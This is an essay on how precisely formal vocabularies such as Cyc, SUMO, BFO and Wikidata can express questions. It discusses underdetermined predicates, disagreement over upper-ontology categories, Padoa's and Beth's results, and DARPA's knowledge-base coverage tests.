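Adding axioms to short entries can help with these gaps, but there is a limit to what axioms can do.

An interpretation of a vocabulary assigns a thing to each constant and a set of pairs to each two-place predicate. Each axiom is true under some interpretations and false under others. Adding an axiom can therefore only rule out interpretations, and logic provides no basis for choosing among those that remain.

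SUMO's three statements about employs rule out very little. Each one only forbids certain pairs, so all three are true in a world where nobody employs anybody. In the Cyc entry, only the line denying transitivity requires any employment to exist, because a relation can fail to be transitive only if it contains a chain of pairs.

A less extreme case shows the practical problem. Suppose Bo is a nurse on the hospital's payroll and has a childminder. Ada works on the wards for an agency. Compare two relations, "pays the wages of" and "directs the paid work of".

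| Pair | Pays the wages of | Directs the paid work of |
|---|---|---|
| St Mary's and Bo | yes | yes |
| St Mary's and Ada | no | yes |
| The agency and Ada | yes | no |
| Bo and the childminder | yes | yes |

Both relations satisfy every formal line in Cyc's entry for employees. They hold between agents who exist at the same time, neither ever holds in both directions, and any pair they relate is also related by having a worker and by being affiliated. Neither relation is transitive, since St Mary's neither pays nor directs the childminder. Both also satisfy every axiom in SUMO's entry once the last row is left out, because SUMO requires the employer to be an organisation. The two relations still lead to opposite answers to the question about Ada.

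Cyc's formal lines would still hold if the predicate meant "has as an unpaid volunteer", although the comment excludes that reading. SUMO's axiom about unemployed people does rule out this serious misreading, because unemployed people often volunteer. But it does so only if UnemployedPerson keeps its ordinary meaning, which also has to be established somehow.

Logicians have an exact condition for when axioms do fix a predicate. Let $T(E, O)$ stand for the axioms, where $E$ is the predicate in question and $O$ is every other term. The axioms fix $E$, given the other terms, if any two relations that satisfy them hold of exactly the same pairs:

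$$T(E,O) \wedge T(E',O) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall x\,\forall y\,\bigl(E(x,y) \leftrightarrow E'(x,y)\bigr).$$

The logician Evert Beth proved in the 1950s that, in first-order logic, this happens only when the axioms imply a complete definition of $E$ in the other terms. Partial conditions, however many, don't fix the predicate unless together they imply an "if and only if". For employs, the definition might be "x employs y exactly when there is a work agreement with x as the employer and y as the employee". This would make the agency Ada's employer, provided that everyone reads "work agreement" as a contract of employment. The proviso is needed because her placement at the hospital also rests on an agreement about work.

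An argument associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam goes further by swapping the hospital with a bakery throughout the intended interpretation. StMarys then names the bakery, and employs holds between the bakery and everyone the hospital employed. If the other predicates are adjusted in the same way, every axiom and every stored fact keeps its truth value. Nobody makes this mistake in practice, because people read StMarys as an English name. But the logic doesn't depend on the name, and would work just as well if the constant were X17.

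SUMO's defenders can fairly reply that much of this doesn't matter for deriving conclusions. Whatever follows from a set of axioms is true under every interpretation that satisfies them, so unintended interpretations do no harm during reasoning. They matter when someone has to decide whether a formula fits the actual world. In Cyc, a person made that decision when entering a fact, and the rules then derived conclusions from it. With a vocabulary meant only for questions, the model has to make that decision for each query, so such a vocabulary depends even more than Cyc did on what lies outside the axioms.

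### What the comments add

In Cycorp's 1997 file, the predicate in-Lodged has no comment. Its only formal content is that it is an asymmetric two-place predicate, which is also true of "is taller than" and "is the mother of". Only its name suggests that it means one thing is stuck inside another.

The predicate father has two comments. One describes a biological parent, and the other covers anyone who fulfils the role of father, which may include a stepfather and exclude the biological father. The formal statements fit the biological reading better, because one axiom rules out a child's father's father also being the child's father, whereas a grandfather who helps to raise his grandchild could fulfil the role. That axiom could have alerted someone to the conflict, but the published file contains both comments. The predicate grandchildren has three comments, which are inconsistent about adoption.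 One of the two comments on hungerLevelOf, "Just what it says", gives no definition beyond the predicate's name.

Comments can also be wrong. To show that membership changes over time, Cycorp says, as an example, that Taiwan belonged to the United Nations in 1975, even though the General Assembly had given China's seat to the People's Republic in 1971. A reader who knows the history will ignore the error, but someone who learned the predicate from its examples might infer that membership continues after expulsion.

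Even a careful comment depends on readers understanding its words in similar ways. Both arguments of the predicate `employees` must be agents, and Cycorp describes "agent" as important but very hard to define precisely. Cycorp instead guides readers by noting that it sounds natural to say that Fred wrote an essay, but unnatural to say that his left hand or the solar system did. This probably works well among English speakers with similar habits, because they already agree on most cases.

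### What to expect from a query vocabulary

People who write a vocabulary for querying a world model will face the same choices, so their symbols will probably be about as precise as those of Cyc, SUMO and Wikidata. Writing a question as a formula removes ambiguity about how its parts combine, such as whether "not" applies to the whole sentence. But a predicate is only as precise as its axioms, its examples and its users' shared understanding of its comment.

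The example suggests that extra effort is most useful when it goes into specific cases such as agency staff. If the author added a sentence to each comment saying that agency staff are employees of the agency, not of the place where they work, the range of answers for Cyc would shrink from 0.10–0.70 to 0.10–0.15. SUMO's would shrink to exactly 0.15, and Wikidata's to 0.10–0.30. An axiom about agencies could also narrow the ranges, but another general axiom like asymmetry would not. To write either the sentence or the agency axiom, the author has to think of agency nurses in advance.

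Unlike Cyc, a language model can read the comment, and developers may also be able to teach it a predicate through training examples. But much of what it knows about "employs" comes from people who disagree about whether the word covers agency nurses. Its answers are likely to be dependable where those people agree, and to vary most in cases the vocabulary leaves undecided.

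## Disagreements about the basic categories

The argument types in the last section, such as Agent in Cyc and Organization in SUMO, are classes in a hierarchy. A few classes at the top are meant to cover everything. Supporters of upper ontologies say that groups who sort their terms under the same top classes can combine their data safely, because those classes also control which relations make sense. For example, a process can be part of another process but not part of a person. Cycorp's *Welcome to the Upper Cyc® Ontology* describes its 3,000 or so terms as the most general concepts of "human consensus reality". People who build upper ontologies agree less than that description suggests.

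### Where the top levels divide

The table compares SUMO and Cyc with two other well-known upper ontologies. The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is common in biomedicine. The Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering (DOLCE) aims to capture the categories behind ordinary language and thought.

| | SUMO | Cyc | BFO | DOLCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things that last and things that happen | Object, Process | SomethingExisting, Event | continuant, occurrent | endurant, perdurant |
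| Being a nurse | an attribute or position that a person has | a class of people | a role that a person bears | in an extension, a social concept that applies to a person |
| A statue and its clay | an object and a substance, in separate classes | one thing that belongs to two kinds of class | on the usual reading, one material thing | two things in the same place |

The four come closest to agreeing on the first row, which separates things like Ada, who is wholly present at every moment of her life, from things like her night shift, which unfolds in parts and is never all present at once. But ISO 15926, a standard for data about oil and gas plants, does not accept even this division. It treats a pump as extended in time as well as space, so "the pump in 2024" is a part of the pump.

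Roles cause more trouble. If "nurse" is a class of people, Ada is one nurse even if she has two nursing jobs, but if it is a role and each job brings its own, she counts as two. A hospital manager and a census official could both ask for the number of nurses and want different totals. SUMO's builders did not always make the same choice. The older axiom for `employs` puts unemployed people in a class, `UnemployedPerson`, although being out of work is as temporary as being a nurse.

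Whether a statue and its clay are one thing or two is an old philosophical puzzle. Suppose a sculptor buys a lump of clay on Monday and shapes it into a statue on Tuesday, and somebody squashes it on Wednesday. The clay exists on Monday and Thursday, when the statue does not. Since one thing can't both exist and not exist on the same day, the clay and the statue seem to be two things. In DOLCE they are two things, and the clay "constitutes" the statue for a day. The objection is that a statue made of five kilograms of clay weighs five kilograms, not ten. On the opposing view, there is only the clay, and "statue" describes it during one phase, much as "teenager" describes a person.

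Cyc's builders distinguished substances from objects by how their classes behave. In his 1995 article, Lenat observed that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. A single thing can belong to classes of both kinds. In the abstract for a 2005 Ontolog Forum talk (*Ontolog invited Speaker Presentation*), Lenat described Cyc's treatment of substances and objects as an "approximate yet adequate" engineering solution. Cyc also had several models of time, each in its own context.

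Teams working without knowledge of one another would explain only some of this variety. SUMO took inspiration from Cyc (Forbus 2019, *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*), but its top level still differs from Cyc's.

### Attempts at a standard

SUMO was a starter document for an IEEE working group that considered several other candidates and never issued a standard. Some potential users did not expect one to matter much. DAML's *Expectations for Ontologies* (2002), a slide from a US military research programme on machine-readable web data, predicted that different communities would adopt their own ontologies, and that agreement would be easier on small, focused sets of terms. It described the role of upper ontologies such as OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, as helping to translate between the others. Barry Smith, the philosopher who leads BFO's development, wrote in 2004 that people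 had largely abandoned the original project of a single top-level ontology that was both non-trivial and widely adopted. The mailing-list post *Wikipedia on upper ontology* reproduces the passage.

In March 2006 the developers of several upper ontologies, including Cyc, SUMO, BFO and DOLCE, met at the Upper Ontology Summit near Washington. In a joint statement, they committed to working out how their ontologies relate to one another, rather than trying to choose one over the others.

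The eventual international standard, ISO/IEC 21838, follows the same approach. Part 1, published in 2021, lists what a top-level ontology must provide. Part 2, published the same year, presents BFO as an ontology that meets these requirements, and parts published in 2023 do the same for DOLCE and TUpper. Two organisations can therefore comply with the standard and still disagree about whether a statue and the material it is made of are one thing or two.

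The US government has gone further than ISO. In early 2024 the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies adopted BFO, together with the Common Core Ontologies that extend it, as their baseline standards for formal ontology. This settles which categories their builders should use, but it doesn't ensure that two builders will put the same thing in the same category. There is some direct evidence on how consistently people do this with BFO.

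### Eight experts and 46 travel terms

Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes*, tested people who had contributed to BFO. Eight of the 16 people invited completed the survey, and they rated their own expertise at 4.6 out of 5 on average. Each of them read 46 short descriptions of familiar things related to travel, such as a bus driver, a hotel beach and "drinking a beer", and chose the BFO class that fitted best. BFO's classes exclude one another, so each description should have only one right answer.

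The experts chose the same class as the researchers 51% of the time. They chose the most popular class among the experts 69% of the time, a measure that doesn't rely on the researchers' own answers. This second measure makes agreement look higher, because the most popular class is by definition the one that the most experts chose. The eight experts gave an average of 2.65 different answers per item.

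The experts scored 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance; 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With about two dozen classes to choose from, chance agreement is low, so this score implies that two experts picked at random would have agreed on a little over half of the items.

The experts did well on some parts of BFO. All of them classified "bus driver" and "tourist" as roles and "person" as an object, which suggests that trained people can learn BFO's unusual treatment of roles. On nine items no expert gave the paper's answer, and seven of those concerned regions of space or of space and time. The paper classified "vacation location" as a spatial region, but most of the experts chose "site". One explained that BFO's regions belong to a fixed Newtonian space, and that places on Earth keep moving through it. On that reading, a resort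 does not stay in the same spatial region.

"Clubbing" shows a different sort of disagreement. Seven of the eight called it a process. The authors called it an aggregate of processes because they thought each person on the dance floor was dancing separately. More training in BFO might not resolve this, since the disagreement is as much about dancing as about BFO.

The study is small and has weaknesses that Stevens and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone saw the questions in the same order, and agreement fell towards the end, either from tiredness or because the hardest classes came last. Some descriptions were vague because they had to avoid giving away the answer, whereas an ontologist could normally ask a subject expert what "hotel beach" meant. Stevens and colleagues may also have been wrong about some items. But the participants had helped to build the ontology and were sorting things they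 had known all their lives, so hospital staff or analysts would probably agree less.

### Kinds and single things in Wikidata

Anyone can edit Wikidata, including its hierarchy of classes. Much of the resulting trouble concerns the distinction between a kind of thing and one particular thing of that kind, which looks simpler than any distinction in BFO. Wikidata's "instance of" property links Ada to human, and its "subclass of" property links human to person.

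A missing relation can cause confusion by itself. In 2001, *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies* examined the top level of WordNet, which then had no "instance of" relation. WordNet listed Macao and Palestine, which are particular places, alongside "trust territory", which is a kind of place. The paper explained that this happened because WordNet's builders had no way to express the difference. Wikidata has an "instance of" relation, but its editors still confuse particular things with kinds.

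Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024), in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, measured the confusion using class order. An individual such as Ada has order 0. A class whose instances are all individuals has order 1, a class whose instances all have order 1 has order 2, and so on. A subclass has the same order as the class above it. A few classes, such as "entity", contain things of every order, but most should have a single order.

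This gives a test for mistakes. If an item *A* is a subclass of *S* and also of some instance of *S*, then *S* cannot have a fixed order, because the first link gives *A* the same order as *S* and the second gives it an order one lower. Patel-Schneider and Doğan found 6,379 Wikidata classes that fail this test, including "human", "ship" and "gene". In 3,037 cases a single item was responsible. Wikidata also marks some classes with an explicit order, and these conflicted too. Of the 3,238 classes marked as third-order, directly or by inheritance, 3,159 were also second-order.

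Some of the mistakes were plain slips. "Bennifer", the press's name for Jennifer Lopez and Ben Affleck as a couple, was listed as an instance of Jennifer Lopez. The entry for Fabio Valentini was an instance of itself. Wikidata had 113 mistaken loops like this, which left 1,171 classes without a fixed order, because a chain of instances that goes round in a circle never reaches an individual. After these loops were broken and some other links were corrected by hand, the number of classes with implausibly long chains (order 6 or more) fell from 1,413 to 722. Other repairs worked less well. Removing a link that had put more than 3,000 chemical classes into conflict left almost all of them still in conflict by a different route, through protein families.

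The problem has grown. According to Patel-Schneider and Doğan, Brasileiro and colleagues counted 15,177 cases in early 2016 in which a class was both an instance and a subclass of another class. Dadalto and colleagues counted about 2 million a little over five years later. The second team used a filtered copy of the data, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but a 134-fold increase is far more than Wikidata's growth in that time. The new cases were concentrated in biology. Dadalto and colleagues blamed bulk imports by automated tools and the ambiguity of "is a" in ordinary language.

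A high count reflects real ambiguity as well as carelessness. The human insulin gene is an instance because it is one of some 20,000 genes in the human genome, but it is also a class because it is a kind of thing with a copy in nearly every cell of every person. A biologist who counts genes and one who studies copies of them would need different links, and both would be right for their own work.

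Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, came to a similar conclusion after applying a strict rule that an entity that is an instance of something meaningful may not also be a class. They drew five samples of 100 entities from each of six subject areas. In most areas at least 40% of the sampled entities broke the rule, and in areas such as genetics and geography 80% to nearly 100% did. These figures overstate the damage because they include harmless extra links. Zhao and Takeda concluded that forcing each entity to be either a class or an instance would be impractical and have no theoretical basis. They prefer to separate the senses in which an entity is classified.

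Disagreements about categories can change what a query counts. In Wikidata, the instances of "iPad" are models, such as the fifth-generation iPad Air, so a query for the number of iPads returns the number of models. Patel-Schneider and Doğan suggest that "iPad model" would be a better label. With the current label, a developer who wants to know how many iPads a school owns could write a formally correct query and get the answer to a different question.

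### Sex and gender

Everyone agrees about the facts once someone points out the two meanings of "iPad". Sex and gender are harder because people disagree about what the categories should be.

Wikidata has long recorded sex and gender in a single property, "sex or gender". Its values for people include male, female, non-binary, trans woman and trans man. If someone counts the women who have won a prize by querying for "female", the count leaves out winners whose entries say "trans woman". Whether the person includes or omits "trans woman" in the query, they take a position on whether trans women are women. The single property also makes it impossible to tell whether "female" comes from a birth certificate, the person's own description of herself, or an editor's guess based on her first name.

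*Queer Identities, Normative Databases* (Weathington and Brubaker, 2023) examines these problems in how Wikidata represents queer people. *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022) connects them to an older criticism of Cyc, that an encyclopedia which presents itself as neutral can hide whose view it contains. Cyc at least had a single management that could settle disagreements. On Wikidata, the editors who take part in a discussion decide, and a later group can reopen the decision.

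Someone writing a vocabulary meant only for questions can replace the disputed category with narrower predicates, such as describesSelfAs(person, gender, year) and sexRecordedAtBirth(person, sex). This is harder to do in a general database. People who disagree about who is a woman can often agree about what somebody's birth certificate says. The vocabulary's author doesn't have to settle the dispute, but anyone asking about the prize still has to say which of the narrower questions they mean.

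### Two kinds of tree

Lenat thought that people worried too much about the top level of an ontology, because a poor choice only makes the knowledge base longer. He liked to tell a story about the ontology of a Japanese project called Electronic Dictionary Research, which he saw at a 1986 conference in Tokyo. Its most basic division was between things with souls and things without, and large trees had souls while small trees did not. The only harm, he said, was that facts about trees, such as their need for water and sunlight, had to be entered twice.

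For storing knowledge, this is largely right, and the cost can be even lower than he said. If a top level splits a natural class into *k* pieces, a rule about the whole class becomes *k* rules, so *N* rules become at most *kN*. But one extra definition,

$$\text{Tree}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{LargeTree}(x) \vee \text{SmallTree}(x),$$

lets the builders write every later rule about trees once. The *N* rules then cost *N* + 1.

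The definition also lets people ask whether there is a tree in the park. Without it, a person who asks only about large trees will get "no" for a park full of saplings, with no sign that the question excluded saplings. So an odd division in a query vocabulary is tolerable as long as somebody has noticed it and defined the class that people want.

The division still affects some questions. Suppose a learned model correctly represents an oak as exactly four metres tall, and a user asks whether it is a LargeTree. If the vocabulary's comment gives no threshold, the model might return 0.5. As with the blended answer about Ada, the uncertainty would be about what the question means, not about the oak.

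Questions about age cause a worse problem. Suppose someone planted the oak in 1990, it passed the threshold for large trees in 2010, and the ontology does not allow anything to change from soulless to souled. Then the small tree must have ceased to exist in 2010 and a new thing begun. In 2026, the tree's age is 16 under that ontology and 36 under any sensible one. The clay statue raises the same difficulty in a more practical form. Suppose a guardrail checks whether an action would destroy anything of value. Squashing the statue counts as destruction if the statue is a separate object from the clay, but not if there is only clay, which is still there afterwards. In that case, the check catches the loss only if its author thought to include the statue's shape.

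Most questions don't depend on these disagreements. For example, the answer to "Did the hospital employ Ada in 2024?" is the same whether "nurse" is a role or a class of people. The choice of top-level categories matters for questions about how many things there are, whether something is still the same thing, or what general kind of thing it is. An author who avoids such questions, or spells out what to count, can ignore much of the philosophy.

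Lenat's example is also unusually simple, since everyone on the Japanese project presumably put the large trees on the same side. Stevens and colleagues make the same point about BFO. They expect that a mistake will do little harm to query answers if an ontology's builders make it consistently, but a shared ontology will contain inconsistent choices, which will make queries miss things. In their survey, only half of the experts called a hotel beach a site. If each expert had entered some hotel beaches into a common database, a query for all sites would have returned about half of them. No fixed number of extra rules would repair that, because the beaches in the two groups would differ only in who entered them.

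Connecting one ontology to another also takes skilled labour. Reed and Lenat's *Mapping Ontologies into Cyc* describes 15 years of linking outside vocabularies to Cyc, including WordNet and several large lists of drugs. Until then, the work had needed trained ontologists talking with subject experts. If a poor top level only meant writing some extra rules, translating between top levels should have been closer to clerical work. A learned model might now do much of this work, though it would have to use the same definitions that divided the BFO experts.

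The tree example also shows only one kind of error. The Japanese ontology made a distinction that nobody needed, and a definition can remove such a distinction. When a vocabulary leaves out a distinction that somebody does need, as the "sex or gender" property does, two people can have identical entries and still differ in what the question is about. Extra rules can't separate them, because every rule has to be written in the same vocabulary.

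## Questions the vocabulary cannot express

When a vocabulary leaves out a distinction that people need, some of their questions have no formula. The coverage of a vocabulary is the share of people's questions that someone can write in it. If question $q$ comes up with frequency $f(q)$, and the frequencies add up to 1, then

$$\text{coverage}(V) = \sum_{q \,:\, q \text{ has a formula over } V} f(q).$$

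A formula expresses a question only if it gives the right answer in every possible situation. Suppose all the volunteers at St Mary's happen to be retired and none of the paid staff are. A query for retired people who work there would list exactly the volunteers, but it would miss a student who volunteered later. A vocabulary's coverage also depends on who is using it, because a payroll clerk and a historian of nursing have different questions.

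### What composition adds

A vocabulary can cover much more than its list of terms, because people can combine those terms to make new ones. In Cyc, LiquidForm(nitrogen) names liquid nitrogen by applying a function to a constant. With 1,000 substances and ten such functions, 1,010 entries yield 10,000 more names after one application and another 100,000 after two. Many of these are useless, such as the liquid form of wood. But Lenat and colleagues did not need a separate entry for liquid nitrogen, which suited their aim of having only as many terms as necessary.

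Formulas can also combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a vocabulary has only employsIn, hasPaidWorker and hasWorker, the three predicates from the example about Ada. None is specifically about volunteers, but a formula can still pick out volunteers.

| Ada's tie with the hospital | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | employsIn | 0.10 |
| Agency nurse or contractor | hasPaidWorker and not employsIn | 0.60 |
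| Volunteer | hasWorker and not hasPaidWorker | 0.15 |
| No tie | not hasWorker | 0.15 |

No combination of terms in the vocabulary distinguishes an agency nurse from a contractor. The model assigns a probability of 0.55 to Ada being an agency nurse, but a user can learn only that the probability is at most 0.60.

*Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) describes a team at the research institute SRI International that had to answer the question "What risks can Iran expect in sponsoring a terrorist attack in Saudi Arabia?" without a predicate for risk. The team counted an event as a risk of an action if the action would cause the event and the event would harm whoever performed the action. They also counted preventing something that would have benefited the performer. The model behind these rules needed five predicates. The team's starting vocabulary, a general one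 derived mostly from Cyc, already had predicates for causing, harming and benefiting, but they had to add "prevents" and "enables".

### Padoa's test

In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that a vocabulary cannot express a concept. If two possible situations contain the same things and agree on every predicate in the vocabulary, but differ on the concept, then no formula over the vocabulary can express that concept.

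Suppose the only predicate is parent(x, y), and Kim and Robin are the parents of Lee. In situation A, Kim is Lee's mother and Robin is the father. In situation B, these roles are reversed.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| parent | (Kim, Lee), (Robin, Lee) | (Kim, Lee), (Robin, Lee) |
| mother | (Kim, Lee) | (Robin, Lee) |

The simplest formulas, such as parent(Kim, Lee), have the same truth value in A and B. So do formulas built from them with "not", "and" or "or". "Every" and "some" range over the same three people in both situations, so every formula has the same truth value in A and B. "Kim is Lee's mother" is true in A and false in B, so no formula can express it.

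By Beth's theorem, a defining formula exists whenever the axioms allow no such pair of situations. An author who is unsure whether a vocabulary can express something can therefore look for a formula and a pair of situations at the same time, since one of the two must exist.

Adding a predicate for being female repairs the example:

$$\text{mother}(x,y) \leftrightarrow \text{parent}(x,y) \wedge \text{female}(x).$$

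But suppose Kim and Robin are both women, and one supplied the egg while the other carried the pregnancy. Swapping their roles doesn't change who is a parent or who is female, so no formula that uses only those two terms can identify which of them gave birth.

The test also shows why the SRI team needed "prevents". Suppose a country signs a defence pact and its neighbour never attacks. In one case the neighbour would have attacked without the pact, and in the other it never wanted to. Both cases contain the same events with the same causes, but the pact prevented an attack only in the first. Causal links between events can't express this difference unless the vocabulary also has terms for what the neighbour wanted.

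A choice of notation can also fix the answer to a question in advance. Chaudhri and colleagues changed "mother" from a relation between two people into a function, as in mother(John) = Sue, because their theorem prover could sometimes find shorter proofs from equations. They note that a function guarantees that every individual has exactly one mother. A user can still ask whether Lee has two mothers, but the answer will be "no" for everyone, whatever the facts are.

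### The long tail

Coverage also depends on how unevenly people use relations. As an illustration, assume that people's questions draw on 100,000 relations, and that the use of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so that the second commonest comes up half as often as the commonest. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, but nobody has shown that the relations in people's questions do. The commonest $n$ relations then account for this share of all uses:

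$$s(n) = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{100{,}000} 1/r} \approx \frac{\ln n + 0.577}{\ln 100{,}000 + 0.577}.$$

For $n$ = 10,000 this is 9.79/12.09, or about 81%. A question that needs three independently drawn relations can be written as a formula only if all three are on the list, which happens about $0.81^3$, or 53%, of the time.

| Relations in the vocabulary | Share of uses | Share of three-relation questions |
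|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 24% |
| 3,000 | 71% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 53% |
| 30,000 | 90% | 73% |

Under the same assumptions, covering 90% of three-relation questions would take about 66,000 relations.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because the relations in one question usually come from the same subject. Suppose that three-quarters of questions are about familiar subjects, where the vocabulary covers 95% of uses, and a quarter are about unfamiliar ones, where it covers 40%. The vocabulary still covers about 81% of uses overall, but 66% of three-relation questions now have a formula, compared with 53% under independence. That share is 86% for familiar subjects and 6% for unfamiliar ones.

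Measured distributions would be better than invented ones, but the obvious data fit poorly. The long tail that Ripoll and colleagues mention in Wikidata consists of entries, many of which have only a few properties. Counts of how often editors use each property would come closer, but automated tools have loaded some kinds of statement in bulk, whether or not anybody asks about them. Logs of people's queries contain only questions that the vocabulary could already express.

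### DARPA's tests with new questions

In the late 1990s the US military research agency DARPA spent $34 million on a three-year programme called High-Performance Knowledge Bases. Part of it tested how well large knowledge bases answered questions their builders had not seen. Two teams, led by the companies Teknowledge and SAIC, built systems to answer questions about a fictional crisis in the Persian Gulf. Teknowledge's team used Cyc. SAIC's team, which included SRI, started from about 3,000 general terms, most of them from Cyc.

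The organisers generated the questions by filling slots in templates that the teams had in advance. One template was for questions about the risks or rewards a given country or group would face in a given kind of action. The templates allowed billions of questions, too many to prepare for one by one. *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, SRI's final report (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000), describes the first year's schedule. The teams answered 110 new questions immediately, had four days to improve their systems, and then answered the same questions again along with new, similar ones. The organisers then changed the story of the crisis and repeated the cycle.

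Subject experts graded the answers. On sample questions the teams could practise on, Teknowledge's system got full marks for correctness on nearly 80% of the questions it answered, and SAIC's on nearly 70%. On the first unseen batch, both did so on about 60%. That rose to about 70% after the four days of improvements and fell back to about 60% on the fresh batch. After the story changed, Teknowledge led by about ten points. Its system also answered more of the questions in every round.

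A fall of 10 to 20 points between practised and new questions is fairly small, but the conditions were easy. The templates limited what the questions could be about, and the teams could add terms during the four days. The scores also don't measure vocabulary coverage alone, since a system could fail because it lacked a rule or because its search failed to find a proof.

Questions varied a lot even within one template. SRI's report lists ten questions from a template about what typically underlies a decision to act, such as a country's decision to impose sanctions. One rule pattern could handle six of them. Of the other four, one depended on the economics of an oil pipeline, and three asked for something like a military capability or a diplomatic reward rather than a type of interest.

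### How many terms each new task reused

The programme also produced a measure closer to coverage, the rate of reuse. If a new task needs $n$ terms and $k$ of them already exist, the rate is $k/n$. *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues, 1999) studied reuse in the programme's first year and found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others. SRI applied the measure over two years, counting how many of the terms in its final knowledge base were already in earlier ones.

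| Earlier vocabulary | Terms in all statements | Terms in if-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| The general terms, mostly from Cyc | 16% | 29% |
| SRI's knowledge base after the first year | 21% | 33% |
| SRI's knowledge base just before the final test | 62% | 78% |

The report's text gives the three rates as roughly 15%, 35% and 80%, which match the overall figures in its table only for the general terms.

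The low figure for the first year's knowledge base is the most surprising. Only about a fifth of the final terms came from the previous year's work, even though the same group was working on the same fictional crisis for the same sponsor and many of the test questions were repeats. The second year added new kinds of actions and interests, as well as historical cases. Judging by the last row, nearly two-fifths of the final terms were added during the final evaluation.

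These rates probably understate coverage, because "terms" includes the names of individual things, and adding a name for one more armed group is easy. If-then rules mention fewer individuals, which may be why their rates are higher. Chaudhri and colleagues also observe that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's, so some new terms may have duplicated old ones. In *The Best Reuse comes from Use*, former Cycorp developer foxvog (2023) reports that he found Cyc very reusable in later jobs on medical records, food recipes and business messages, and thinks this may be because he knew it so well. That is one person's recollection, but people plausibly reuse more of a vocabulary when they know what is in it. A language model that has read all the definitions might do better than SRI's engineers.

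SRI also looked, less formally, at how reuse varied by subject. The general terms included everything the team needed for time, and for paths such as a pipeline from one place to another. They included a term for one country bordering another but none for "eastern" or "western". They covered weapons but not ballistic missiles, so the team added a class for the question "Has post-Shah Iran launched ballistic missiles in wartime?" The team wrote that question as a formula with four conditions: something was an attack, Iran carried it out, the weapon was a ballistic missile, and the attack began after the Shah's reign ended.

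The formula leaves out wartime. A peacetime strike on an exile group's camp would make it true, while a missile that Iran test-fired during a war would not. A count of the questions the system could handle would include this one, because an engineer wrote a formula and a program answered it, but the question isn't covered under the strict definition.

### How Wikidata's list grows

Wikidata lets users add properties, and the list has grown from roughly 1,000 in 2014 to more than 12,000. Most of these properties are external identifiers, which link an item to its entry in another database, such as a museum catalogue. They help users find things elsewhere, but each one lets users ask little more than what number a catalogue gives to something. The range of questions users can ask has therefore grown much less than the number of properties.

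Any Wikidata editor can propose a property by giving its name, description, value type and some examples. Other editors discuss the proposal for at least a week, and if enough of them support it, an administrator or a volunteer with special permission creates the property. Reviewers often ask whether an existing property with a qualifier would work instead. This limits near-duplicates and leaves editors to express other relations by combining existing terms.

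A property therefore exists only if somebody wanted it enough to argue for it. Ripoll and colleagues report that most editors keep to a few areas that interest them and typically don't know how other people use their contributions. So the list of properties probably reflects what editors like to record more than what other people want to ask.

### Missing facts and missing predicates

Most research on gaps in Wikidata is about missing facts. Ripoll and colleagues reviewed 45 papers and found that the largest group concerned gender. One finding was that male-dominated occupations greatly outnumber female-dominated ones in Wikidata. Because the researchers typically used only two categories, men and women, their studies can't show whether the gap extends to other gender identities.

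Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, measured how detailed entries are, using features such as the specificity of their values and the number of sources and languages. Among oil paintings, 48% of the Brazilian ones and none of the French ones fell into a group of bare entries. They don't conclude that editors are biased, since the difference may also reflect which sources are available.

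If Wikidata's entry for a Brazilian painting doesn't say what the painting depicts, a fact is missing. Wikidata has a "depicts" property, so anyone can write the query, and a learned model could answer it from a museum's website or estimate a probability from similar paintings. But if a town carries the painting through the streets every June, and no property or combination of properties can record this, a predicate is missing. The model may have read a dozen articles about the procession, but nobody can ask about it in that vocabulary.

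Tools for finding gaps tend to miss predicates that the vocabulary lacks, because they compare entries using existing properties. Nwachukwu and colleagues describe one called Recoin, which finds the five most common properties that similar items have and a given item lacks. It subtracts their average frequency from 1 to get a completeness score, so if similar items have the five properties 70% of the time on average, the entry scores 0.3. A property that nobody has created has a frequency of zero, so it never appears among the five.

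Their own measure of specificity also gives little weight to rare properties. It scores a property $p$ with value $v$, within a group $C$ of comparable items, as

$$\frac{N(p)}{|C|} \times -\log_2 \frac{N(p,v)}{N(p)},$$

where $N(p)$ is the number of statements that use the property and $N(p,v)$ the number of items with that value. Take 1,000 paintings with 800 "depicts" statements, 100 of which name the same saint. The logarithm gives 3, and the score is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Now suppose editors create a property for processions and use it on eight paintings, each with a different procession. The logarithm again gives 3, but the score is 0.008 × 3 = 0.024. This weighting suits the purpose of finding entries that contain only standard facts. It also means that a new property hardly affects the scores until editors have used it widely, even if it records the most important thing about the paintings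 that have it.

### New subjects

The DARPA results suggest that a fixed vocabulary applied to a subject it was not designed for will have most of the terms for time, place and who did what, but will lack many of the subject's own kinds of thing and the relations between them. Most questions need both sorts of term. At SRI's rates for if-then rules, the general terms alone would be enough to write about 2% of questions that need three independently drawn terms. The vocabulary SRI had after nearly two years on the same subject would be enough for 47%. Both figures are too low because people are reluctant to reuse other people's terms, but the gap between them is large.

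Coverage would then be lowest on the subjects where a learned model's answers are most useful. On an old subject, people can look things up and check the model's answers against what they find. On a new pathogen or a new kind of contract, the model may have been trained on everything written so far, while the people who study the subject have not yet settled on terms. A guardrail could still query the model about whether an action would cause harm, because "harm" is general enough to be in any vocabulary. It would lack the specific questions that let somebody check the reasons for the model's answer.

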